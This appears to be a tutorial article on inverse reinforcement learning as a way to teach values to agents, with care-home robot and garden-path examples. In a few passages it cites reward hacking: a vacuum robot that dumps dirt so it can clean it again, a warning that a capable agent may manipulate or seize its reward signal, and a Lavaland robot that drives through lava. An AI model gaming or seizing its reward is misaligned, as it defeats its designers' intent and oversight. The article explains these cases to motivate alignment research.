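# Teaching Values to an AI Agent by Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Weighted Features

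## Background: inferring a reward from what people do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. A program gets a record of what a person, an animal or another machine did, plus a model of the surroundings. It then looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour, meaning a rule for scoring each step under which the recorded behaviour earns a high total. Its uses so far have mostly been practical. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists aerobatics with a remote-controlled helicopter, route prediction for taxis, and robots that move among people without bumping into them. Some AI researchers have also hoped to use IRL to give machines human values that nobody knows how to write down.

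### The forward problem

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent, meaning any program or robot that acts, learns how to behave from rewards and penalties. It tries different actions and gradually settles on those that bring rewards. Kasenberg's blog post *AI Ethics* (2017) compares this to training a golden retriever puppy, except that the agent receives a number instead of a treat, positive for a reward and negative for a punishment.

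Suppose the agent is a robot that carries soup to the residents of a care home. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next: where the robot is, whether it has the soup, and whether the door in front of it is open. The *actions* are the things it can do, such as roll forward, knock, or hand over the bowl. A *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. It uses probabilities because actions can fail. For example, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses a grid world in which a move in a chosen compass direction fails 30% of the time and the agent moves at random instead. A *policy* specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

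The reward function then scores each step. A good agent maximizes the total reward over time, not just the next reward, since otherwise the robot would never fetch the soup from the kitchen. Most methods also discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a delivery worth 1 point counts for 0.59 after five steps and 0.35 after ten, so the robot scores higher by delivering sooner. A γ closer to 1 gives later rewards more weight. Abbeel and Ng used 0.99 in their grid, which gives a horizon of roughly a hundred steps.

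The states, actions, transition function, reward function and discount factor make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the earlier history does not affect what happens next. The usual kind of reward function likewise depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

The *value* of a policy π is the discounted total that it earns on average:

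V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Here s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states the agent passes through, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. Solving an MDP means finding an optimal policy, one with the highest possible value.

### Turning the problem round

All of this assumes that somebody has supplied the reward function, which is often the hard part. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for cleaning up as much dirt as possible and can also empty its own container. Its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again repeatedly. The designer should have rewarded it for a clean floor instead of for the amount of dirt it cleaned up.

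Abbeel and Ng note that a driver has to balance several goals, including keeping a safe following distance, staying away from the kerb and pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, and not changing lanes too often. A reward function for driving needs an exact weight for each. Although both researchers could drive competently, they did not believe they could specify the weights with any confidence. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* asks exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. In practice, engineers tend to tweak the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

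Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, reversed the reinforcement learning problem by starting with measurements of an actor's behaviour over time and inferring the reward function the actor is optimising. They wanted to use this to learn skills from experts and to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is trying to achieve. In Arora and Doshi's more formal version, the learner is given an MDP without its reward function and a set of demonstrations, each a recorded sequence of states and actions. It must find the reward function that best explains the demonstrations.

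AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) relates IRL to revealed preference, economists' practice of inferring what people want from what they choose. IRL uses long sequences of choices, whereas work on preferences usually deals with one-off choices. For example, a carer who turns away from a hungry resident's door looks indifferent if that choice is viewed alone, but the longer sequence shows the carer going to the kitchen and bringing back food.

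The inference depends on assuming that the demonstrator (the person whose behaviour is recorded) acts optimally or nearly so. Even then, there is usually more than one reward function that fits the behaviour. For example, a reward function that gives zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell already treated this problem as central.

### Rewards as weighted features

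A table with a separate reward for every state soon gets out of hand, so researchers often assume a simpler form:

R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₖfₖ(s)

Each f is a *feature*, a measurable property of the state (or of the state and action together), and each w is the *weight* that multiplies it. In the standard setup, the designer chooses the features and the algorithm finds the weights.

A positive weight adds to the score of every step on which the feature is present, so an agent maximising the total will seek it out. A negative weight takes something off, and the agent will steer clear. Abbeel and Ng showed this with a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of several styles, among them a "nice" one that put avoiding collisions first and a "nasty" one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. Their program had 15 features to work with, covering the car's lane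 and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. It produced these weights for six of them:

| Feature | "Nice" driver | "Nasty" driver |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | −0.0767 | +0.2340 |
| Off the road, left | −0.0439 | −0.1098 |
| Left lane | +0.0077 | +0.0092 |
| Middle lane | +0.0078 | +0.0487 |
| Right lane | +0.0318 | +0.0576 |
| Off the road, right | −0.0035 | −0.0056 |

The six signs agree except for collisions, and that one is enough to turn a careful driver into a menace.

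The sizes of the weights matter as much as their signs, because the agent adds up the rewards and penalties. With the "nice" weights, one step of collision cancels the reward from about two and a half steps in the right lane. So an agent will accept a penalty if doing so earns enough reward elsewhere.

### Feature expectations

There is a neat way to separate what a policy does from how much anyone cares about it. The *feature expectations* of a policy, written µ(π), are the average discounted totals of each feature when the agent follows that policy:

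µ(π) = E[ f(s₀) + γf(s₁) + γ²f(s₂) + … ]

This is a list of k numbers, one per feature. Now put the weighted sum into the formula for a policy's value. The weights are the same at every step, so they come outside the average:

V(π) = E[ w·f(s₀) + γ w·f(s₁) + … ] = w·µ(π)

The dot means multiplying each weight by its matching feature expectation and adding up the results. The sum is the policy's value.

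For example, suppose the soup robot has two features, "soup handed over" and "entered a room uninvited", and γ is 0.9. One policy barges in at step 1 and hands over the soup at step 2, so its feature expectations are 0.81 (0.9²) for soup and 0.9 for intrusion. Another policy knocks, waits, and hands over the soup at step 4, so its feature expectations are 0.656 (0.9⁴) for soup and 0 for intrusion. Soup has a weight of +1. If intrusion has a weight of −0.5, barging in is worth 0.81 − 0.45 = 0.36 and knocking is worth 0.656, so the robot knocks. If intrusion has a weight of −0.1, barging in is worth 0.72, so the robot barges in. The switch comes at about −0.17, and a negative weight closer to zero than that has no effect on the robot's behaviour.

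A learner can estimate a demonstrator's feature expectations without knowing any weights, by averaging the discounted feature totals over the recorded demonstrations. For the "nice" driver, the estimates were 0.60 for the right lane, 0.20 for the middle lane and zero for collisions, scaled so that the lane and off-road figures add up to one. The learned policy's corresponding values were 0.60, 0.23 and 0.0001.

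If two policies have the same feature expectations, they have the same value whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng use this to guarantee that their program performs about as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own reward function, provided that the features can express it. The program may never recover that reward function, so the guarantee is more useful for building a competent driver than for learning what the demonstrator values.

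### Two meanings of "value"

That last sentence used "values" in the everyday sense, meaning the things people hold to be good or right. In reinforcement learning, value is a number, the discounted total above. The literature often switches between the two senses. Under the nasty driver's reward function, which rewards collisions, a policy of ramming other cars has a high value, though hardly anyone would call it good. From here on, "the value of a policy" means the number, and "human values" has the everyday sense.

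A second distinction is between teaching a task and teaching a norm. Delivering soup is a narrow task. It has an end, anyone can check whether the bowl arrived, and a handful of features describe it fairly well. "Do not enter someone's room without their consent" is a norm, a standard of conduct that members of a community expect of one another and may enforce with blame. It has no end point and applies whether the robot is carrying soup, laundry or nothing, and the resident can give or withdraw consent. The calculations above treated this norm as one more part of the task, and breaking it subtracted about a sixth of the reward for delivering a bowl of soup.

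That treatment is disputed. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that an agent must represent norms explicitly, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) questions the broader idea that every goal amounts to maximising a reward.

### Why Russell and colleagues turned to IRL

The proposal to use IRL for human values appears in Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's article, which first came out in 2015 and was the basis for an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. The proposal comes under *validity*, the question of whether a system that meets its formal requirements might still do things nobody wants, as the vacuum cleaner does.

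They argue that in the long term people will probably want agents that act on their own, with a good deal of power, across many domains, and that spelling out human preferences for all those domains may not be practical. A utility function (a score for outcomes) that covered an entire body of law is far out of reach, they write, and even a literal rendering of the law would disappoint, because legislators count on human readers to apply it flexibly and to bring background values that a machine may lack. Giving the agent a reward signal is also risky, since a sufficiently capable agent may try to manipulate the signal or seize control of it. The remaining option is a system that learns values while it runs. The article's example is IRL, in which the system watches a rational or nearly rational actor and infers what that actor prefers.

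The article suggests IRL only briefly and tentatively, saying that it "may offer a viable approach", though the idea later drew much discussion. The next sentence mentions alternatives, including methods modelled on how humans acquire ethical values. As Kasenberg describes it, the appeal of IRL is that nobody would have to write down every moral norm and social convention, or keep retuning a reward function by hand.

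Russell soon helped refine the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 paper with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues. The paper points out that a robot should not simply adopt the reward function it infers. A robot that watches people in the morning will learn that they want coffee, but people don't want the robot to seek coffee for itself. The paper instead gives the robot one fixed objective, to maximise the *human's* reward, and lets it learn over time what that reward is.

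Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the person performs the task efficiently, as if no robot were there, but efficient performance is often poor teaching. For example, someone who makes coffee quickly doesn't show the robot where the backup supplies are. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" instead treats the problem as a cooperative game in which both players receive the human's reward but only the human knows what it is. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to ask.

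### Copying actions, and asking for comparisons

One reason to infer a reward is that copying what people do runs into trouble when the situation changes. Copying, or *imitation learning*, needs no theory of what the person wanted. Many systems do it with supervised learning, in which a program fits a rule to examples. The rule maps each state to the action that the demonstrator took there. Abbeel and Ng note that motorway traffic is different every time, so retracing an expert's path would not work. Kasenberg adds that the robot may not have the right body, since a machine on wheels cannot copy the steps of someone with legs.

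Abbeel and Ng compared several methods in their grid world. The simplest repeated the expert's action in any state where it had seen the expert, and acted at random everywhere else. Their own method came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations. The grid favoured their method because its true reward was a weighted sum of the features the program had, but the reason for the result applies beyond the grid. Arora and Doshi explain that a small change in the environment, such as noisier movements, can make a learned policy useless while the reward function stays as good as before. If builders move a wall in the care home, a robot that has learned "soup to the resident, no intrusions" can plan a new route, which a robot that has only learned "turn left here" can't do.

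The reward function can be reused only where its features still apply. Kasenberg doubts that it can transfer to an environment with completely different states, even when the moral principles are much the same.

The other rival keeps the learned reward and changes the evidence. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of an agent moving about, and asked which they preferred. The program fitted a reward function to the answers by assuming that a clip with a higher total reward is more likely to win:

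P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the predicted total rewards of the two clips. If the totals are equal, each clip has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to about 73%. The agent then trained on the fitted reward while people continued to compare clips.

Learning from feedback lets people teach behaviour they could never perform, as long as they can recognise it done well. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which no human could have demonstrated because the robot's joints differ from a human's. The drawback is that this evidence consists of what people say about short clips, whereas IRL uses what people did while pursuing their own goals.

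Christiano and colleagues also replaced named features with a neural network that represents the reward, but learning from comparisons doesn't require one. Some of the earlier work they cite fitted a weighted sum of hand-coded features to people's preferences. Comparisons can also be combined with demonstrations. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a system by Ibarz and colleagues that started from human demonstrations and then added comparisons, assuming that a human's attempt always beats the agent's. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also draws on both, with the explicit aim of learning human values.

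## Choosing the features and collecting the demonstrations

Before a program can compute any weights, people have to choose the features and collect the demonstrations. Both steps take a good deal of judgement, and a clever algorithm can't correct a bad choice later.

### Naming the features

The designer usually names the features. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2018) assumes that the learner knows or selects them. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), which learns rewards for language models, still leaves the choice to the practitioner. For the soup robot, that person might be an engineer who has never worked a night shift in a care home. An engineer would think of spills and collisions, while a night carer would probably add "woke somebody up" to the list.

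Some features are binary, such as whether the robot entered uninvited, and others are graded, such as its distance from the nearest person. Arora and colleagues point out that a designer can always replace a graded feature with several binary ones. Distance might become "under half a metre", "half a metre to a metre" and "over a metre". A single graded feature adds the same reward for every extra metre, whereas the binary features each get their own weight, so the program can learn that people hate having a robot within half a metre of them but don't mind how far away it is beyond a metre. The drawback is that the program has more weights to learn from the same recordings.

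A feature can also be too narrow or too broad. If the feature is "woke the resident in room 12", the robot learns nothing about waking the resident in room 13. "Annoyed somebody" is too broad because it covers so much that no sensor could measure it.

### Units and the size of a weight

Suppose the robot earns 0.5 points for every metre it keeps between itself and a sleeping resident. At 2 metres it earns 1 point. If the designer switches to centimetres, the feature's value becomes 200, and a weight of 0.005 gives the same 1 point. The robot behaves as before, but anyone reading the list of weights would think that distance hardly matters.

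*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) puts its features on a common scale so that their weights can be compared. On a scale from 0 to 1, a weight is the reward gained when the feature goes from its lowest value to its highest. The weight still depends on the feature's original range. Going from 0 to 30 metres is worth more than going from 0 to 3, so the same preference about distance gets a bigger weight in a bigger building.

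A feature's units can affect behaviour if the learner starts with assumptions about the weights. In their cooperative IRL experiments, for example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that each weight was equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Under that assumption, a metre of distance can be worth at most 1 point if the feature is measured in metres, but up to 100 points if it is measured in centimetres.

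Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) prove in *Inverse Reward Design* that adding a constant to a feature doesn't change the inference, because every possible run gains the same amount of reward. This requires runs of equal length, since otherwise a bonus at every step would favour longer runs.

### What the list leaves out

Because a policy's value depends only on its feature expectations, the reward can't account for anything missing from the feature list. Without a feature for noise, a noisy trip down the corridor at 3 a.m. scores the same as a quiet one, whatever the weights. Bobu and colleagues note that replacing the weighted sum with a neural network doesn't help, because the network still receives only the listed features. Omitting a feature can even cause the learned weight on another feature to have the wrong sign.

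In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) studied teachers and learners that see different features. Their smallest example is a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The teacher has a feature for each cell, but the learner has a feature only for the middle cell. The best policy is to go to the right-hand end and then step back and forth between the last two cells. The learner cannot distinguish this from going to the left-hand end and stepping back and forth there, because both policies spend the same amount of time in the middle cell. So the learner can match the demonstrations perfectly on its one feature and still end up with the worst policy.

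The teacher can limit the damage by giving a worse demonstration, hovering between the third and fourth cells. The learner might then hover between the second and third, which is a much less serious mistake.

Haug and colleagues measure this danger with a number called the *teaching risk*. First scale the true weights so that their squares add up to 1. If the learner simply lacks some of the features, the teaching risk is the square root of the sum of the squared weights on the missing ones. In the example, the only feature the learner has carries no weight, so the risk is 1, the maximum. Adding a feature for the right-hand cell brings it down to 0.77, and adding one for the left-hand cell as well brings it down to 0.45. If the learner matches the teacher on every feature it can see, then

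difference in true value ≤ teaching risk × distance between their full feature expectations

In a 20-by-20 grid with 100 features, learners with a low teaching risk performed consistently well, while the performance of those with a high risk varied a lot. Many high-risk learners still did fine, so the bound is pessimistic. The researchers also wrote a teaching program that repeatedly gives the learner the available feature that lowers the risk most. Over 100 random grids, with 70 features to choose from, it clearly beat choosing features at random. It did almost as well as a much slower program that simulated the learner's training with every candidate feature.

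To calculate the teaching risk, the teacher has to know the true weights as numbers, as well as what the learner can see. Most carers could not state their weights, just as Abbeel and Ng could not state theirs. The teaching risk is therefore more useful for explaining why features matter than for deciding which ones a care home should add.

### Learning features from people

Bobu and colleagues let people teach a feature without knowing any weights. A person guides a robot arm by hand from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach "too close to the laptop", for instance, the person starts with the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away. Each position in this *feature trace* should score higher than all the later ones, so a trace of 31 positions, about the average in their experiments, gives 465 comparisons. They train a small neural network on these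 comparisons to learn the feature, using the same formula that Christiano and colleagues applied to pairs of video clips.

The robot also needs to detect when a feature is missing. When a person pushes the arm during a task, the program calculates the most efficient push that would have changed its known features in the same way. If the real push was much less efficient, the person was probably correcting something those features don't cover, and the robot asks for traces.

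An expert taught six features to a real robot arm with seven joints. Four traces were enough to teach height above the table or distance from the laptop, but a complicated feature about passing between two objects needed more. When the researchers then removed one feature from the robot's list, teaching that feature with traces gave a reward closer to the true one than training a neural network on demonstrations, whatever the amount of data.

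Twelve volunteers, all with technical backgrounds, also taught features with a mouse in a simulator, because the pandemic kept them from using the real arm. Their features still did better than the neural network when the robot was missing only one feature. They no longer did better when the robot had to build its whole reward from them, although the network had the advantage of expert demonstrations on the real arm.

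The volunteers had been told which features to teach, which is easier than working out what a robot has overlooked. Bobu and colleagues also expect difficulty with abstract features, such as comfort, and with features that switch abruptly, such as constraints. This could make norms hard to teach, because a feature like "entered without consent" switches abruptly.

Such features may be better described in language. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), a language model proposes missing features, and the program checks whether the reward with those features added explains the demonstrations. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a person's instruction to identify which of five features matter, such as a mug's tilt or its distance from a laptop, so that the learner is less likely to rely on coincidences in the demonstrations.

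*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, a system that can add, broaden or remove features. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds a feature for the laptop, broadens it to all electronics and removes an irrelevant one about a bowl. It then learns the weights from demonstrations. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1 in seven grid-world tests. The 2024 method, which can only add features, fell to 0.59 when the task required a broader one. Twelve people who typed corrections to a simulated arm also rated FLEX as better at understanding what they meant.

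FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or surprising ones. For example, it may miss that a resident likes being woken for soup.

### How many demonstrations, and of what

More recordings make the estimated feature expectations more accurate, though halving the error generally takes about four times as many. The recordings can arrive in batches. Arora and colleagues' program updates its averages with each new batch and stops when further batches no longer improve the fit.

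More recordings of the same routine won't help with situations that never come up. If a robot would find a resident on the floor in one delivery round out of a hundred, fifty recorded rounds have about a 60% chance of containing no fall, and it takes about 300 rounds to reduce that chance to 5%. If neither the recordings nor the program's model of the building includes a fall, every policy scores zero on "left a resident on the floor", so any weight on that feature fits the evidence, even a large positive one.

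Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed *Inverse Reward Design* for a similar problem. In their Lavaland example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target. The engineer doesn't think of lava, so the reward has no penalty for it, and a robot that optimizes this reward exactly as written drives straight through lava. Their method treats the reward as evidence only about the places the engineer had in mind. One version uses the reward to generate demonstrations in the lava-free world and runs IRL on those. The weight on lava could then be almost anything, so the robot plans for the possibility that lava is bad and drives round it.

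Going around lava is sensible, but a robot delivering soup that went around a fallen resident in the same way would fail to help them. The paper also suggests that an uncertain robot ask for help, which suits a care home better.

A demonstration can also fit several explanations by coincidence. In an example from Bobu and colleagues, a person demonstrates keeping a cup away from a laptop. From one demonstration, the robot might equally conclude that the person wants the cup upright or likes curved paths. Recordings from varied situations help to separate these explanations, especially situations where the task and the norm conflict. If carers never have anything to gain by entering without knocking, any negative weight on intrusion, however small, explains why they knock. A carer who keeps waiting while the soup goes cold shows that the weight is large.

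The choice of demonstrators also matters, because IRL learns from people who behave badly as readily as from anyone else, and people who behave well may still disagree with each other.

### Ordinary behaviour and deliberate teaching

Carers might just do their jobs while the robot records them, or they might try to teach it. Cooperative IRL allows for teaching. In its coffee example, the person might show the robot what to do when the pot has sat on the hot plate too long, and the robot might ask about the button with the steam symbol.

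Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small game to show why an expert can do better by teaching. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Only the person knows what the items are worth. If a paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51, a person who thinks only about the first round makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that staples are much better and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore earns 0.02 less in the first round but 4.1 more in the second.

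The researchers also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a grid world, using 500 random sets of weights for 3 or 10 features. The expert demonstration headed for the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The instructive one also visited other good spots, and the robot did better with it on every measure. A program generated both kinds, so the experiment doesn't show whether people teach like this.

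A robot that assumes a person is teaching it will infer more from what that person does, which can lead it to false conclusions. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) imagine a robot that sees someone walk along a pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. Someone who is just going somewhere is equally likely to use either if both are allowed, so a robot that started at even odds should now put the chance that the grass is off limits at two thirds. A teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, to show that it was, so a robot that assumes it is watching a teacher becomes certain that the grass is off limits. If the person was just going somewhere, the robot may have learned a norm that doesn't exist.

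Milli and Dragan prove that, given some mild assumptions about how the person and the program respond to each other, mistaking a teacher for an ordinary person is never worse than mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher. They also used data from 60 people who moved through grids of safe and dangerous tiles. Some earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned whatever a learner scored after watching them. The program that assumed ordinary behaviour did at least as well as the one that assumed teaching, even with the people who were trying to teach, possibly because people vary in how much they teach. This suggests asking people to teach but having the program interpret their moves as ordinary behaviour.

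### Learning from failures

Good demonstrators rarely show a robot what to avoid, because they avoid it themselves. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, found that ordinary IRL could learn a reward that was flat around an obstacle, as if hitting it made no difference. Their method adds recordings that somebody has labelled as failures. It looks for a policy whose feature expectations match those of the successes and differ from those of the failures. Within those limits it keeps the policy as random as possible, to avoid inferring more than the recordings support.

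Each feature gets one weight from the successes and another from the failures, and the reward uses their sum. The success weight rises when the current policy has less of the feature than the successes do, and falls when it has more. The failure weight is

failure weight = (policy's feature expectation − failures' average) / λ

where a smaller λ (lambda) makes the failures count for more. Suppose the failed runs bump into people 0.8 times on average, the current policy does so 0.3 times, and λ is 5. The failure weight on bumping is then −0.1. If the next policy bumps into people only 0.1 times, the weight becomes −0.14, which pushes the policy further away from the failures.

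Failed runs are rarely wrong in every respect. If they reach the right room as often as the policy does, the failure weight on reaching the room is zero, and only the successful runs determine how that feature is rewarded. The program also starts with a large λ and gradually reduces it, so at first it learns mainly from the successes.

Shiarlis and colleagues first tested learning from both successful and failed runs in a simulated grid with a target and a moving obstacle. In the first version, the agent in the failed runs headed only for the obstacle. In the second, it also reached the target. In the third, the successes showed only how to reach the target and the failures showed only collisions. The method did better than ordinary IRL in all three versions. In the first, it did so even when the successes came from 2,000 starting positions and the failures from only five.

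For a more realistic test, an expert steered a telepresence robot politely past people 47 times. The 59 failures came from a simulator, where the driver deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood next to them. With 1,401 binary features, the method again matched the good behaviour better than ordinary IRL did, but the two were about equal at avoiding the bad behaviour.

Nobody knows the true reward behind the expert's driving, so the researchers used ordinary IRL to fit one reward to the successes and another to the failures. They treated these as the true rewards and generated new demonstrations from them. The test therefore shows that the method can recover rewards of this kind, but not whether passers-by would find the robot polite.

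*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) points out that the method depends on labelled failures and on a known list of features. But labels are easier to supply than weights, because most people can tell that a robot has barged in even if they couldn't say how many bowls of soup would make up for it. *GRACE* (2025) also learns from good and bad demonstrations, but has a language model write the reward as code.

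### A checklist before computing the weights

- Describe two ways of doing the job that people would judge very differently. If their feature totals are the same, a feature is missing.
- Check that the robot can detect whatever the demonstrators were reacting to.
- Put the features on a common scale and write down the range of each.
- Count how often each feature occurs. If it never varies, the recordings can't determine its weight.
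- Look for features that always occur together, and record situations that separate them.
- Include cases where following the norm cost the demonstrator something.
- List the emergencies that nobody has recorded. Stage them if possible, and otherwise have the robot call for help.
- Note whether the demonstrators were teaching or just working, and who decided which runs were failures.

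## Computing the weights, with a worked example

Suppose the care home's garden has three routes from the gate to the back door, and someone records which one each of thirteen people takes.

| Route | Steps | Crosses the flower bed | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the bed | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Short way round | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Long way round | 8 | 0 | 3 |

We need to find two feature weights, w₁ for each step and w₂ for crossing the bed. The routes are short enough to ignore discounting, so their rewards are 4w₁ + w₂, 6w₁ and 8w₁.

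### If people always take the best route

The simplest assumption is that the most common route is the best one. The six-step route must then score higher than the eight-step route, so 6w₁ > 8w₁, which makes w₁ negative. It must also score higher than the route over the bed, so 6w₁ > 4w₁ + w₂, which means w₂ < 2w₁. So people dislike walking, and they dislike crossing the bed more than taking two extra steps.

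Nothing else about the weights follows from the inequalities. If w₁ is −1, bed weights of −3 and −1,000 both fit. The exact number of people who took each route doesn't affect the inequalities, which would be the same if all thirteen had taken the six-step route.

Ng and Russell worked out the general version in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities when the agent always does what the demonstrator did, and Pₐ the table when it takes some other action a. As The Gradient presents the result, a list of rewards R, one per state, makes the demonstrator's policy optimal exactly when, for every a,

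(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1, and (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists the value of every state under the demonstrator's policy. Multiplying this list by P₁ gives the average value of the next state after the demonstrator's action, and multiplying it by Pₐ gives the same for the alternative. In every state, the average for the demonstrator's action must be at least as high as the average for the alternative. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives this from the definition of an optimal policy. The current state's reward cancels because the agent gets it whichever action it takes.

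A reward of zero everywhere still satisfies the inequalities. Ng and Russell therefore look for the rewards that maximise the gap in value between the demonstrator's action and the next best one, with a penalty for large rewards so that most states have a reward of zero. The course slides from Brown University (2024) also cap each reward, since otherwise the program could widen the gap without limit by scaling up every reward. Linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a weighted sum subject to inequalities, can solve this quickly.

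In the garden, if neither weight may exceed 1 in size, the widest gap comes from w₁ = −0.25 and w₂ = −1. The six-step route then scores 0.5 higher than each of the other two, and one crossing lowers the reward as much as four steps do. But the figure of four comes from the rule for choosing among the solutions, and would be the same if nobody had crossed the bed.

### Maximum entropy IRL

To use the counts, a program needs a model of people who usually choose well but not always. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give each route the probability

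P(route) = exp(w·f(route)) / Z

where f(route) lists the route's feature totals and Z is the sum of exp(w·f) over all the routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra point of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely.

Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread. Many distributions over routes can usually reproduce people's average feature totals, and the formula gives the most even one. It therefore includes only the preferences that the averages require. For example, if the gardener opened another six-step path on the far side of the bed, we couldn't tell from the averages how people divide between the two six-step paths, and the model would give them equal shares.

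The program looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Taking logarithms, the average log-probability per person is

L(w) = w·f̄ − log Z(w)

where f̄ is the list of average feature totals in the recordings. The slope of w·f̄ is just f̄. The slope of log Z is the sum of f(route) × exp(w·f(route)) / Z over all the routes, which is the average that the model predicts. So

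gradient = demonstrated average − predicted average

If people show more of a feature than the model predicts, its weight goes up, and if they show less, it goes down.

The thirteen people took 82 steps in total, an average of 6.31 each, and crossed the bed an average of 0.08 times. With both weights at zero, the model gives each route a probability of one third, so it predicts an average of 6 steps and 0.33 crossings. The first gradient is therefore +0.31 for steps and −0.26 for the bed.

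The step weight rises at first, as though people enjoyed walking. They walked further to avoid the flowers, but while the bed weight is zero, the model can account for the extra distance only with a positive step weight. As the bed weight falls, the model predicts that fewer people will cross the bed, so its predicted number of steps rises. Once that number passes 6.31, the gradient for steps turns negative. If each update adds a tenth of the gradient, the step weight climbs for seven updates, to +0.084, before it starts to fall. It doesn't drop below zero until the bed weight has passed −0.51, so stopping the program before then would give a step weight with the wrong sign.

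The garden is small enough to solve by hand. Three times as many people took six steps as took eight, so two steps must divide a route's probability by 3:

w₁ = −(ln 3)/2 = −0.549

Nine times as many went the short way round as went over the bed, so 4w₁ + w₂ must be ln 9 less than 6w₁:

w₂ = 2w₁ − ln 9 = −3.296

The ratio is exactly 6, so one crossing counts against a route as much as six steps do. The weights also predict unrecorded choices. If the gardener laid a five-step path that avoided the bed, about 55% of people should take it.

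The model's perfect fit to the thirteen choices is no evidence that it is right, because with three routes and two weights it could have fitted almost any counts.

### From a garden to a city

A program can list three routes, but a 20-step walk with four possible moves at each step has about a trillion possible paths. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them. Their program works backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the paths onward from each state. These sums give the probability of each action in each state. The program then works forwards from the start, using those probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each state, and from that the predicted feature averages. When actions can fail, the method is approximate and assumes that chance has little effect on behaviour.

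In the journal version of their survey, Arora and Doshi (2021) describe a loop that many IRL methods share. The program solves the MDP with its current reward, compares the result with the demonstrations, adjusts the reward and repeats. Solving the MDP takes most of the time, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts in each state, so twenty yes-or-no facts about a care home give over a million states.

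Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road map had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described the types of road, speeds, lanes and turns on a route. The program learned from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403, given where each began and ended.

| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% shared |
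|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| One action at a time | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning looks for weights that make each recorded route score better than every alternative by a clear margin. This works badly when drivers are inconsistent. The improvement over it is modest, but the weights are easy to interpret because the researchers could convert them into seconds of driving. For instance, each extra road segment counted as 1.4 seconds of driving, whatever its length, which means the drivers avoided routes made up of many short streets.

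### Bayesian IRL

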